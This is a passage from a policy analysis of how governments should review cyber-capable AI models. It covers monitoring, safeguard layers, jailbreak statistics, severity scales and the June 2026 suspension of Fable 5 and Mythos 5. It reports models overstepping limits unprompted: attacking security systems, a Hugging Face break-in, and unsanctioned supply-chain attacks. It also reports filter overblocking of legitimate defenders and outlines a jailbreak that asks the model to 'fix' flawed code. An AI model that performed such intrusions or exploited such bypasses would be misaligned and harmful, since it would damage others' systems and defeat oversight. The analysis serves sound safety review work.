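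The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch and restrain the model under test. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies did almost exactly that, because their tests produced too much data for people to examine. Model M's reviewers would have the same difficulty, because 59 runs at 73.1 million tokens each would use about 4.3 billion tokens, far more than a team could read in 30 days.

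AI monitors can search that material and alert a person, but network controls should block outside connections even if every monitor fails. The duty official also needs the authority to stop the test without first considering the release date. If an alert stops all four copies for two days, the reviewers can still finish on time because their schedule has four spare days. If they had planned on three copies, they would already be short of time and under pressure to restart before they knew what had happened.

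## Checking the safeguards

Sometimes a government and a developer agree that a model would be dangerous without safeguards. OpenAI accepts this about GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the reviewers' own tests show that Model M can break into a well-defended network, and its developer accepts the result. The case for release then depends on whether the safeguards stop attackers from using that ability, and whether Model M stays out of other people's systems when nobody has asked it to break in.

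OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly summarizes the safeguards on a cyber-capable model. The company's leaders based their decision on a longer internal Safeguards Report, which includes details that could help attackers. A government reviewing a similar release should request the equivalent internal report first.

### What each layer should stop

| Layer | What it should stop | Evidence that it works |
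|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Requests for prohibited help, including disguised ones | Refusal rates with the filters off, including against attack methods the developer did not use in training |
| Filters on requests, answers and the model's internal activity | Harmful help the model was willing to give | Block rates on requests that have already got past the refusals |
| Restricted access | Strangers using the least restricted version | Attempts by testers to fool the identity checks; records of stolen accounts |
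| Account monitoring | Attacks split into innocent-looking pieces | Time to an alert in staged misuse; past suspensions |
| Monitoring of the model itself | Break-ins that no user requested | Tests that give the model a chance to overstep; a list of the products covered |
| Response | Continued use of a jailbreak after its discovery | Time from first use to repair; tests of reworded versions |

A refusal rate can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can try again after a refusal. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also measures how often a model withstands a series of attempts by an attacker that adapts to its answers.

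A good result for one model doesn't carry over to its successor. Infobae reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and that OpenAI adjusted their refusals.

The results of tests of what a model does unprompted depend heavily on the scenario. OpenAI built one such test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Yet in September UK AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that others rely on. Both results can be true, because a test modelled on the last accident may be a poor guide to whether a model will cause a different kind.

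### How layers fail together

Suppose 8.5% of harmful requests get past Model M's refusals, and its filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two safeguards' mistakes are unrelated, 0.85% of harmful requests get past both. If every wording that gets past the refusals also gets past the filter, the figure is 8.5%. Reviewers can find out which is closer to the truth by collecting the harmful answers Model M gives and running the filter on those alone.

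Developers can make shared mistakes between refusals and filters less likely by training the two separately, as OpenAI does for biology. The reviewers should ask whether Model M's developer did the same for cyber.

Some layers also depend on others. In OpenAI's two-stage filter, a fast program picks out conversations about cyber or biology, and a slower one decides whether to block the answer. If the fast program misclassifies an attack as ordinary programming, the slower one doesn't check it. The two stages are therefore not independent protections.

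Coverage can also vary between products. OpenAI doesn't apply its monitor for unauthorised model behaviour to one of its programming interfaces, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the requests or pause the work. Where the monitor has full coverage, it runs alongside the model, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor intervenes. Attackers can choose which product they use, so the reviewers should list which layers cover each product and test the least protected one.

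### Measuring resistance to jailbreaks

A common measure is the time skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 the British government announced that this time had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The same announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also reported that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

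The number of hours spent on testing is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know what the testers could see. The four private companies that attacked Astra's safeguards could see which stage had blocked them, unlike ordinary customers. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which is more reassuring than the same result from testers with ordinary accounts, though a reviewer would still want to know how long the companies worked.

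What an attacker gains from a jailbreak also matters. OpenAI first checks how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then how much skill the model loses under that jailbreak. Suppose Model M completes 40 of 50 exploit-writing tasks without safeguards but only 4 through a jailbreak. If a free downloadable model completes 10, an attacker would do better with that model. This comparison needs regular updating, because UK AISI found in July that leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

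### What Model M's 1,000 hours show

Outside experts spent 1,000 hours on Model M without finding a universal jailbreak. Assume that such experts find one at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000λ). Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

λ = −ln(0.05) / 1000 ≈ 0.003 per hour, or about one per 334 hours.

So the result is still compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 334 hours of equally skilled effort. Ten such attackers working eight-hour days would reach that total in just over four days. To lower that upper bound to one per 10,000 hours, the developer would need about 30,000 hours without a success, which would cost $6 million at an assumed $200 an hour.

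The constant rate is a convenient but doubtful assumption. Testers learn as they go, so a team's 200th hour may be far more productive than its first. If 100 experts had spent ten hours each on Model M, they would have missed any attack that takes 40 hours to develop. The developer should therefore report the most hours any single team spent, along with the total.

The number of attackers also grows after release. If 5,000 people each tried for two hours and were a tenth as productive as the experts, their work would equal another 1,000 expert hours. At the upper bound, they would have a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and whoever found it could publish it for everyone.

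New attack methods can quickly make earlier test results obsolete. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A thousand hours of work without that technique would be weak evidence that safeguards can stop an attacker who has it. OpenAI ran a search that used at least 200,000 hours of computing, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and then worked to block them. Model M's reviewers should ask for an automated search as well as human testing.

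Reviewers should also check the expert testers. UK AISI often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6, so it is surprising that the testers found none in Model M in 1,000 hours. Model M's safeguards may be much stronger, or its testers may have been less skilled or had less access. To find out, reviewers can give the same testers a system with a weakness the reviewers already know about and see whether the testers find it.

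A determined attacker will probably find a way past the safeguards eventually, so it matters a great deal how quickly the developer repairs them. Suppose equally skilled attackers spend 1,000 hours a week on Model M and succeed at the upper-bound rate, finding about three universal jailbreaks a week. If the developer takes two days to notice and repair each one, at least one will be usable more than half of the time. If it takes four hours, at least one will be usable about 7% of the time.

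Model M's developer has provided no evidence about how it responds to jailbreaks. The reviewers could arrange a drill with one or two of its senior managers, use a known jailbreak from an ordinary account, and time how long the rest of the company takes to notice. After the developer makes a repair, they should try reworded versions of the jailbreak to see whether the repair fixed the weakness or only blocked one prompt.

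### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Model M's developer said only that the experts found no *universal* jailbreak, so they may have found narrower ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that are probably harmless, narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Developers have no agreed test for "universal". Anthropic and its partners are trying to agree on a standard definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

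In a later post, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools give the same help | The jailbreak greatly speeds up expert attackers |
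| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor can raise the resulting level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but cannot lower it. A jailbreak that adds no capability is always CJS-0. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

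The weak point in scoring a jailbreak is judging how easily others could discover it. A low score for a secret jailbreak makes sense if nobody else will find it, but a hostile state might already have found it. A government should also score jailbreaks itself, since a developer has a reason to give low scores to jailbreaks in its own product.

*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting AI flaws, instead scores jailbreaks on a ten-point scale. 40% of the score depends on how many developers and models a jailbreak affects, and the rest on its flexibility across subjects and the danger of its output. If ten models from five developers were tested, a jailbreak that completely unlocked Model M but failed on the other nine would score 6.65. One that worked on all ten but produced output half as dangerous would score 8.5. That ranking may help someone tracking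 the whole industry, but it could mislead a state reviewing one exceptionally capable model.

OpenAI says it is also working with other companies on a common rating. A shared scale would let a state write clear rules, such as requiring a developer to report any CJS-3 jailbreak within a day. But it would help only with jailbreaks that somebody reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* found that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone, without requiring a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay for them.

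### What government testers have found

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that it at first thought attackers couldn't use. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. This attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A team that knew only conventional software security, or only AI, would probably have missed the attack.

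Anthropic reported in September 2025 that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. The company redesigned part of its safeguards to counter that whole type of attack. Such a redesign is more useful than blocking one prompt, so a reviewer should ask which of the two a developer has done.

In 2026, jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 led to further repairs. The evidence on Fable 5 is harder to judge. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the public learned of this verdict from Anthropic, in the month when officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. Readers can't tell how long CAISI tested the safeguards or what access it had.

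### When filters block defenders

Defenders routinely do penetration testing and write exploits, but Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters to block both until it has better ways to limit such help to people it can trust. The filters should allow benign work such as repairing known flaws, but Anthropic sets them to catch some probably harmless requests too, as a "safety margin" against missing harmful ones. When the company retrained a filter in June to stop a reported bypass, the new version flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

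Because most users are honest, a filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose Model M receives a million cyber requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. It stops 950 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones. A stricter setting that blocks 99% of malicious requests and 15% of legitimate ones stops another 40 malicious requests and another 99,900 legitimate ones, or about 2,500 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one.

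That may still be justified if one of the 40 would have led to an attack on a power grid, but not if the attacker could rephrase the request while a busy hospital technician gave up. The reviewers should therefore look at completed tasks as well as blocked requests. They could ask working defenders to use the filtered model to find, confirm and repair real flaws, then record which jobs fail and how much longer the others take. A blocked request that goes to a slightly weaker model, as happens with Fable 5, hinders defenders less than one that gets no answer.

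Developers should report both how often their safeguards allow harmful requests and how often they block benign ones. SecureBio's test of Astra's biology safeguards found that they refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the share of benign requests they blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%. A reviewer who saw only the refusal rates for harmful requests would have missed that increase. Before demanding a stricter filter for Model M, the reviewers should check whether it would stop attacks that the other layers miss. If it wouldn't, it would block more of defenders' legitimate requests while adding very little safety.

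### General release or vetted users

Developers can reduce this conflict by giving known defenders a less restricted version. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected partners in its Project Glasswing. OpenAI is opening its equivalent, Daybreak Blue, in phases to organisations that apply and individuals who verify their identity. Individuals must also turn on extra account security.

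OpenAI's figures show how much difference vetted access makes:

| Task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Authorised attack exercises | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Vetted users still face limits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, and OpenAI keeps its monitoring on.

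The government has to trust the filters in a general release, because almost anyone can open an account, but in a vetted release it has to trust the developer's choice of users and their ability to protect their accounts. If Model M's developer vetted 2,000 accounts and each had a 0.1% chance of theft or misuse in a year, the chance of at least one case would be about 86%. Vetting also tends to favour large security firms over a small hospital's only technician, who may need the help more.

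Given how capable Model M now appears to be, it would be reasonable to put strict filters on the public version and offer a less restricted version through a vetted programme that admits small defenders quickly. The two versions need different evidence, and the experts' 1,000 hours tested only the public version's filters. Before security firms get the less restricted version, the reviewers should try to join the programme under a false identity. They should also check how quickly the developer notices when a vetted account starts attacking systems its owner has no permission to test.

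## Deciding, and settling a disagreement: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Model M's reviewers have read the logs, run their own tests and attacked the safeguards. With the release a few days away, they now have to state a finding, and the government has to decide what the developer must do in response.

### Four findings and their remedies

If reviewers can only pass or fail an assessment, they will be tempted to pass one with gaps, because failing it means blocking a valuable product over a missing log. Allowing four possible findings gives them more options.

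| Finding | When it applies | Remedy before release | Remedy if the model is already on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The evidence would have revealed an unacceptable risk, and it revealed none | Release, with a record of the version, settings and assumptions | None |
| Sufficient with conditions | The evidence supports release only to certain users, or with certain tools or limits | Release on those terms | A date by which the developer must apply the terms |
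| Insufficient | The evidence could have missed an unacceptable risk | Further tests, with limited release to trusted defenders in the meantime | Further tests by a fixed date, with limits on the disputed function |
| Cannot be determined | Records are missing, or no existing test can answer the question | Limited release with safeguards that assume the worst; no release if the developer is withholding the records | The same safeguards, or suspension if the developer is withholding the records |

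These findings describe the developer's evidence, so a finding of "insufficient" doesn't mean the model is dangerous. If the reviewers find an unacceptable risk that the developer missed, the response should go beyond further tests and may include stopping the release or suspending the model.

The remedy should also address the part of the safety case that failed. If one filter has a flaw, the developer can send the affected requests to a weaker model while it repairs the filter. If criminals have stolen accounts from security firms, the developer can close the vetted programme and keep the public version available. Suspending the whole model makes sense when the danger is serious and no narrower measure would work in time.

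For Model M, the ten range attempts and 1,000 hours of expert attacks are not enough to justify a general release. The developer could still give the model to a small group of vetted defenders while running the missing tests.

### Who should have to prove what

Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for a new model. The developer holds the records, designs the tests and profits from the release. If the government had to prove that Model M was dangerous, the developer could improve its chances of releasing the model by testing it badly.

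Before a release, the developer should have to show that its tests would probably have found an unacceptable risk. The argument for putting the burden on the government instead is that nobody can prove a model safe against every possible attack, so an official who demanded such proof could block any release, including one by a company the government disliked. But showing that the tests were likely to find an unacceptable risk is a more modest requirement, and a developer can reasonably meet it.

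After a release, the government should have to prove more as the remedy becomes more severe. To suspend a model for three days, it should need only a specific, credible reason, because a serious attack could happen in that time. To extend the suspension, it should have to show that the danger is real and that a narrower remedy would fail. The developer should have to supply the records the government needs to show this, and should lose on any point where it refuses.

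The agency's deadline needs a similar rule. If a missed deadline allows a general release, as it would under the American AI Security Act, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. If it blocks the release, the agency can keep a product off the market by doing nothing. A missed deadline should lead to a limited release on conditions written in advance. The deadline should be paused while the agency waits for records from the developer. A general release should follow after a second, final date unless the agency has made a finding.

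A developer also needs a way to appeal to a body other than the office that made the decision. A small panel with security clearances and technical staff could read the classified evidence, give the developer enough detail to reproduce the alleged flaw, and order a new test by people who had no part in the original. An emergency suspension should lapse after perhaps seven days unless the panel confirms it. The government should be able to appeal too, for example if a reviewer has passed a model that an intelligence agency considers dangerous.

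### A worked decision for Model M

Suppose that, before anyone outside the company has tested Model M, there is a 20% chance that it exceeds the danger threshold. Suppose also that a review catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The review would flag 160 of the dangerous ones and pass 40. It would also flag 80 of the safe ones and pass 720. So:

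- if Model M passes, the chance that it is dangerous is 40 / (40 + 720), or 5.3%;
- if the review flags Model M, the chance is 160 / (160 + 80), or 66.7%.

If the reviewers use weak elicitation, such as a token budget far below an attacker's, and this cuts detection to 40%, the review passes 120 dangerous models instead of 40. A model that passes then has a 14.3% chance of being dangerous (120 / 840).

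Whether a 5.3% or 14.3% chance of danger is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and blocking a safe one does 10, mostly through lost help for defenders and lost business. If the only choices are general release and no release, the government should block the model when the chance of danger is above 10 / (10 + 100), or 9.1%. Only a pass from the strong review then justifies release.

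The option of a limited release changes the answer. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, assuming that a limited release prevents 80% of the harm from a dangerous model and causes only 30% of the loss from blocking a safe one.

| Result | Chance of danger | General release | Limited release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass from the strong review | 5.3% | 5.3 | 3.9 | 9.5 |
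| Pass from the weak review | 14.3% | 14.3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| No review by the deadline | 20% | 20 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Flag from the strong review | 66.7% | 66.7 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

Limited release has the lowest expected cost in every row except the last, which also supports making it the default after a missed deadline. But the best choice depends heavily on the assumed costs. If a dangerous release cost only 20 units, general release would be best after a pass from either review, whereas at 1,000 units, withholding the model would be best even after a pass from the strong review. Officials who disagree about Model M may agree about the test results and differ only about these costs, so they should write down their cost estimates before they see the results.

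The same method can estimate the effect of an appeal in which a second team assesses Model M. If that team is equally good and independent, and also flags the model, the chance of danger rises from 66.7% to 94.1%. If it passes the model, the chance falls to 30.8%. That is still too high for a general release on the original costs, but it is close to the threshold of about 26%, below which a limited release becomes the best choice. A second team that repeats the first team's mistakes changes the estimate much less.

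### The suspension of June 2026: what is on the record

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, although there were no agreed findings, remedies or route of appeal. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

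Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got round part of those safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) relays an account of their report from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who had read it at Anthropic's request. Fable refused to review flawed code for security problems, but it repaired the same code when the researchers asked it to. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate flaws. Anthropic later said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

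On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

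The next day David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the administration's account. He said that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and said the government had acted reluctantly. He also denied any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company sought limits on military use of its models.

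Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 100. On 30 June Lutnick announced that he had withdrawn the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

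### What rests on unnamed sources

The public knows much less about how officials reached the decision. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest reconstruction, draws on accounts from more than half a dozen people involved. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about Fable but stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models.

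Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*) that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Sacks said Anthropic could have fixed the jailbreak instead. These versions may describe different calls, but it matters which is right, because Anthropic would have struggled to fix the jailbreak without being told what it was.

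The NSA's role is even less clear. The AI Daily Brief newsletter reported three calls that day, in which Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but wouldn't commit to withdrawing the models. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* says the NSA had concluded that a user could remove Fable's guardrails. Neither account specifies what the agency tested or how long it had, and less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the order.

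Some officials may have wanted controls before Amazon found anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to the earlier Mythos model. The company later disclosed about 50 more, among them a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company's access when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

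One person told Albergotti that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in the talks about Fable. If the suspicion was an important reason for the order, the two sides spent much of June arguing about evidence that did not address it.

Even the government's position before the launch is uncertain. According to one Axios report, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government hadn't objected. Another mentioned "explicit approval". A dated, written finding would have shown which was true and any conditions the government had attached.

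### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic based its argument on what the bypass had unlocked. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. An open letter signed by about 100 security professionals similarly argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

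The administration was more concerned about what a bypass might unlock. An official told Axios that other models didn't count as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Officials feared that if a simple rewording got past Fable's filters within days of launch, a hostile state might soon find one that gave it the underlying model's full abilities. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) cites three people who said officials still believed this after talks at the Commerce Department on 15 June.

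Both sides could be right, because the bypass could be harmless in itself and still be a sign of worse ones to come. To help settle the matter, reviewers could have chosen 50 hacking tasks that Mythos 5 completes and Opus 4.8 doesn't, and tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 with each one. If Fable had completed none, the government's case for an emergency would have been much weaker. If it had completed 20, Anthropic would have had to accept that the bypass was serious. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

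### How the case compares with a sound review

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. So Anthropic probably knew the main facts, but it had to guess whether the government had others. Officials could have told the company which behaviour it had to stop without revealing secret sources in the letter.

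No independent expert publicly checked the evidence before the order. Moussouris knew the subject well and had held two government advisory roles, but Anthropic had chosen her. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her technical points. TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the open letter, also said he had reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic. On the government's side, the NSA had expertise, but it also had a stake in the model because it was using it. Nextgov reported that the order cut off the NSA's access too, so the order is hard to explain simply as the agency protecting its own advantage.

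Anthropic, the company under review, did some testing of comparable models. The government could have repeated the comparison in a day or two, since most of the models were already on sale. Without such a test, it couldn't show that the order removed an ability that attackers didn't already have. Some critics suspected that the government had singled out a company it disliked, which was plausible given senior Pentagon officials' harsh words about Anthropic. But OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request by 26 June, which is evidence against that suspicion.

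The remedy fit the stated problem poorly. Restricting access by nationality would have left an American criminal free to use Fable while locking out a British hospital. The restriction initially barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the filter. It also covered Mythos 5, although the alleged flaw was in Fable's safeguards. The government then let Mythos 5 return before Fable, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. That sequence makes sense only if officials trusted the approved organisations more than they trusted the filters, which would have been a reasonable argument for a limited release from the start.

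The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes this approach as stopping the possible export first and settling the technical merits later. In the earlier calculation, a small chance of a very damaging attack was enough to justify blocking a model. But this argument supports a short pause with a fixed end and an immediate test. The June order had no expiry date, and Fable was unavailable for more than two weeks. The government could have demanded a narrower measure, or Anthropic could have offered one: sending all security-related code repairs to Opus 4.8, where Fable already sent blocked requests, while both sides tested the bypass.

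Anthropic's eventual fix partly supports each side. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's reported technique more than 99% of the time, so the problem was fixable, as Sacks had said. But the filter also flagged more harmless coding requests, which is consistent with Moussouris's prediction that any attempt to fix the problem would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure covers only Amazon's technique, so it doesn't show how the filter handles new ones.

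The last piece of evidence is CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable's safeguards, which the public knows only through Anthropic. The company says the verdict covered the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place on 12 June, which fits Anthropic's account better than the administration's. But the verdict can't show whether Amazon's technique reached any of Mythos's rarer skills, or whether another group would have found a worse jailbreak in July. The government also needed the test to justify the suspension, but it came too late for that and served mainly to end it.

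Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, concludes that Congress should create an AI security review agency with emergency powers and a range of proportionate remedies. He expects critics to say that industry or politicians would capture the agency. He answers that the existing system is already open to capture, because one company's unchecked claims about another's product can decide what the government does. Anthropic had also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by law and based on technical facts.

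### Was access to Fable an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. The rules plainly suit a model's weights, which someone can copy and carry away, but a Fable user never receives the weights and only gets answers to questions sent to Anthropic's servers.

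Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of technology is "a considerable stretch". The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's skills by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

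Another weakness of the letter was that it cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from everywhere. In its favor, it also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible, and suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build hacking tools. The essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models and didn't name any such answers. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered software used over the internet.

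On these readings, the order was easiest to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the weights, and hardest to justify for ordinary users abroad, the people the government was worried about.

Legion, a customer, brought the first legal challenge on 23 June. The American company, which makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Such an order can do most of its damage in days, and an ordinary lawsuit is slow, so a developer or customer needs the quicker appeal described above.

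### Reopening a decision after release

When Lutnick lifted the controls, he kept the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Those commitments include reporting security risks, disclosing malicious use and working with the government on how to release future models (Cybersecurity News, 2026). The government needs some right to reopen a decision, because people will keep finding new ways to use and attack a model. But "circumstances" could mean almost anything, so a developer and its customers can't plan for it.

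A finding on Model M should instead list the events that would reopen it, and what would happen in the meantime.

| Event | What the reviewers should repeat | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or compresses the model | A short set of capability and safeguard tests; the full set if results change | The old version stays on sale |
| The developer loosens a filter, raises usage limits or admits a new group of users | Safeguard tests on the changed product | The old settings stay in place |
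| The model gets new hacking tools, or long runs become much cheaper | Capability tests with the new tools or a larger budget | New tools go only to vetted users |
| Someone uses the model in a serious attack, or the model breaks into a system unprompted | The part of the safety case that the incident contradicts | The developer suspends the affected function or accounts |
| Someone finds a new jailbreak | A severity rating and a comparison with weaker models | Affected requests go to a weaker model until the repair works |
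| A free, downloadable model reaches similar skill | The case for each restriction | Existing limits stay until the review ends |

Small changes shouldn't trigger a full review. The developer could report routine filter updates monthly and let reviewers test a random sample. But it should report any change that loosens the model's restrictions before making it. The developer chooses when to make such a change, so it can't claim there was no time to report it first.

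A jailbreak should have to reach a minimum severity to reopen the finding, because every leading model has some jailbreaks. One rated CJS-3 or above on Anthropic's draft scale could reopen the finding automatically, while a lower-rated one would only have to be fixed and recorded. Under such a rule, the argument about Amazon's bypass would have been largely about whether weaker models could do the same things, which both sides could have tested. Several minor jailbreaks in a month should also count as a warning if they all exploit the same weakness.

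An agency needs to investigate incidents quickly, before evidence is lost. Anthropic said it keeps customers' Fable conversations for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. If Model M's developer did the same, an agency that opened an inquiry five weeks after an attack might find the most useful records gone. The finding should require the developer to preserve those records as soon as it learns of a serious incident.

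Reopening a decision can also lead to fewer restrictions. If a free model can do everything that Model M's filters block, the filters may be hindering defenders while attackers use the free model. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, the finding on Model M should expire after six months even if none of the listed events has happened.
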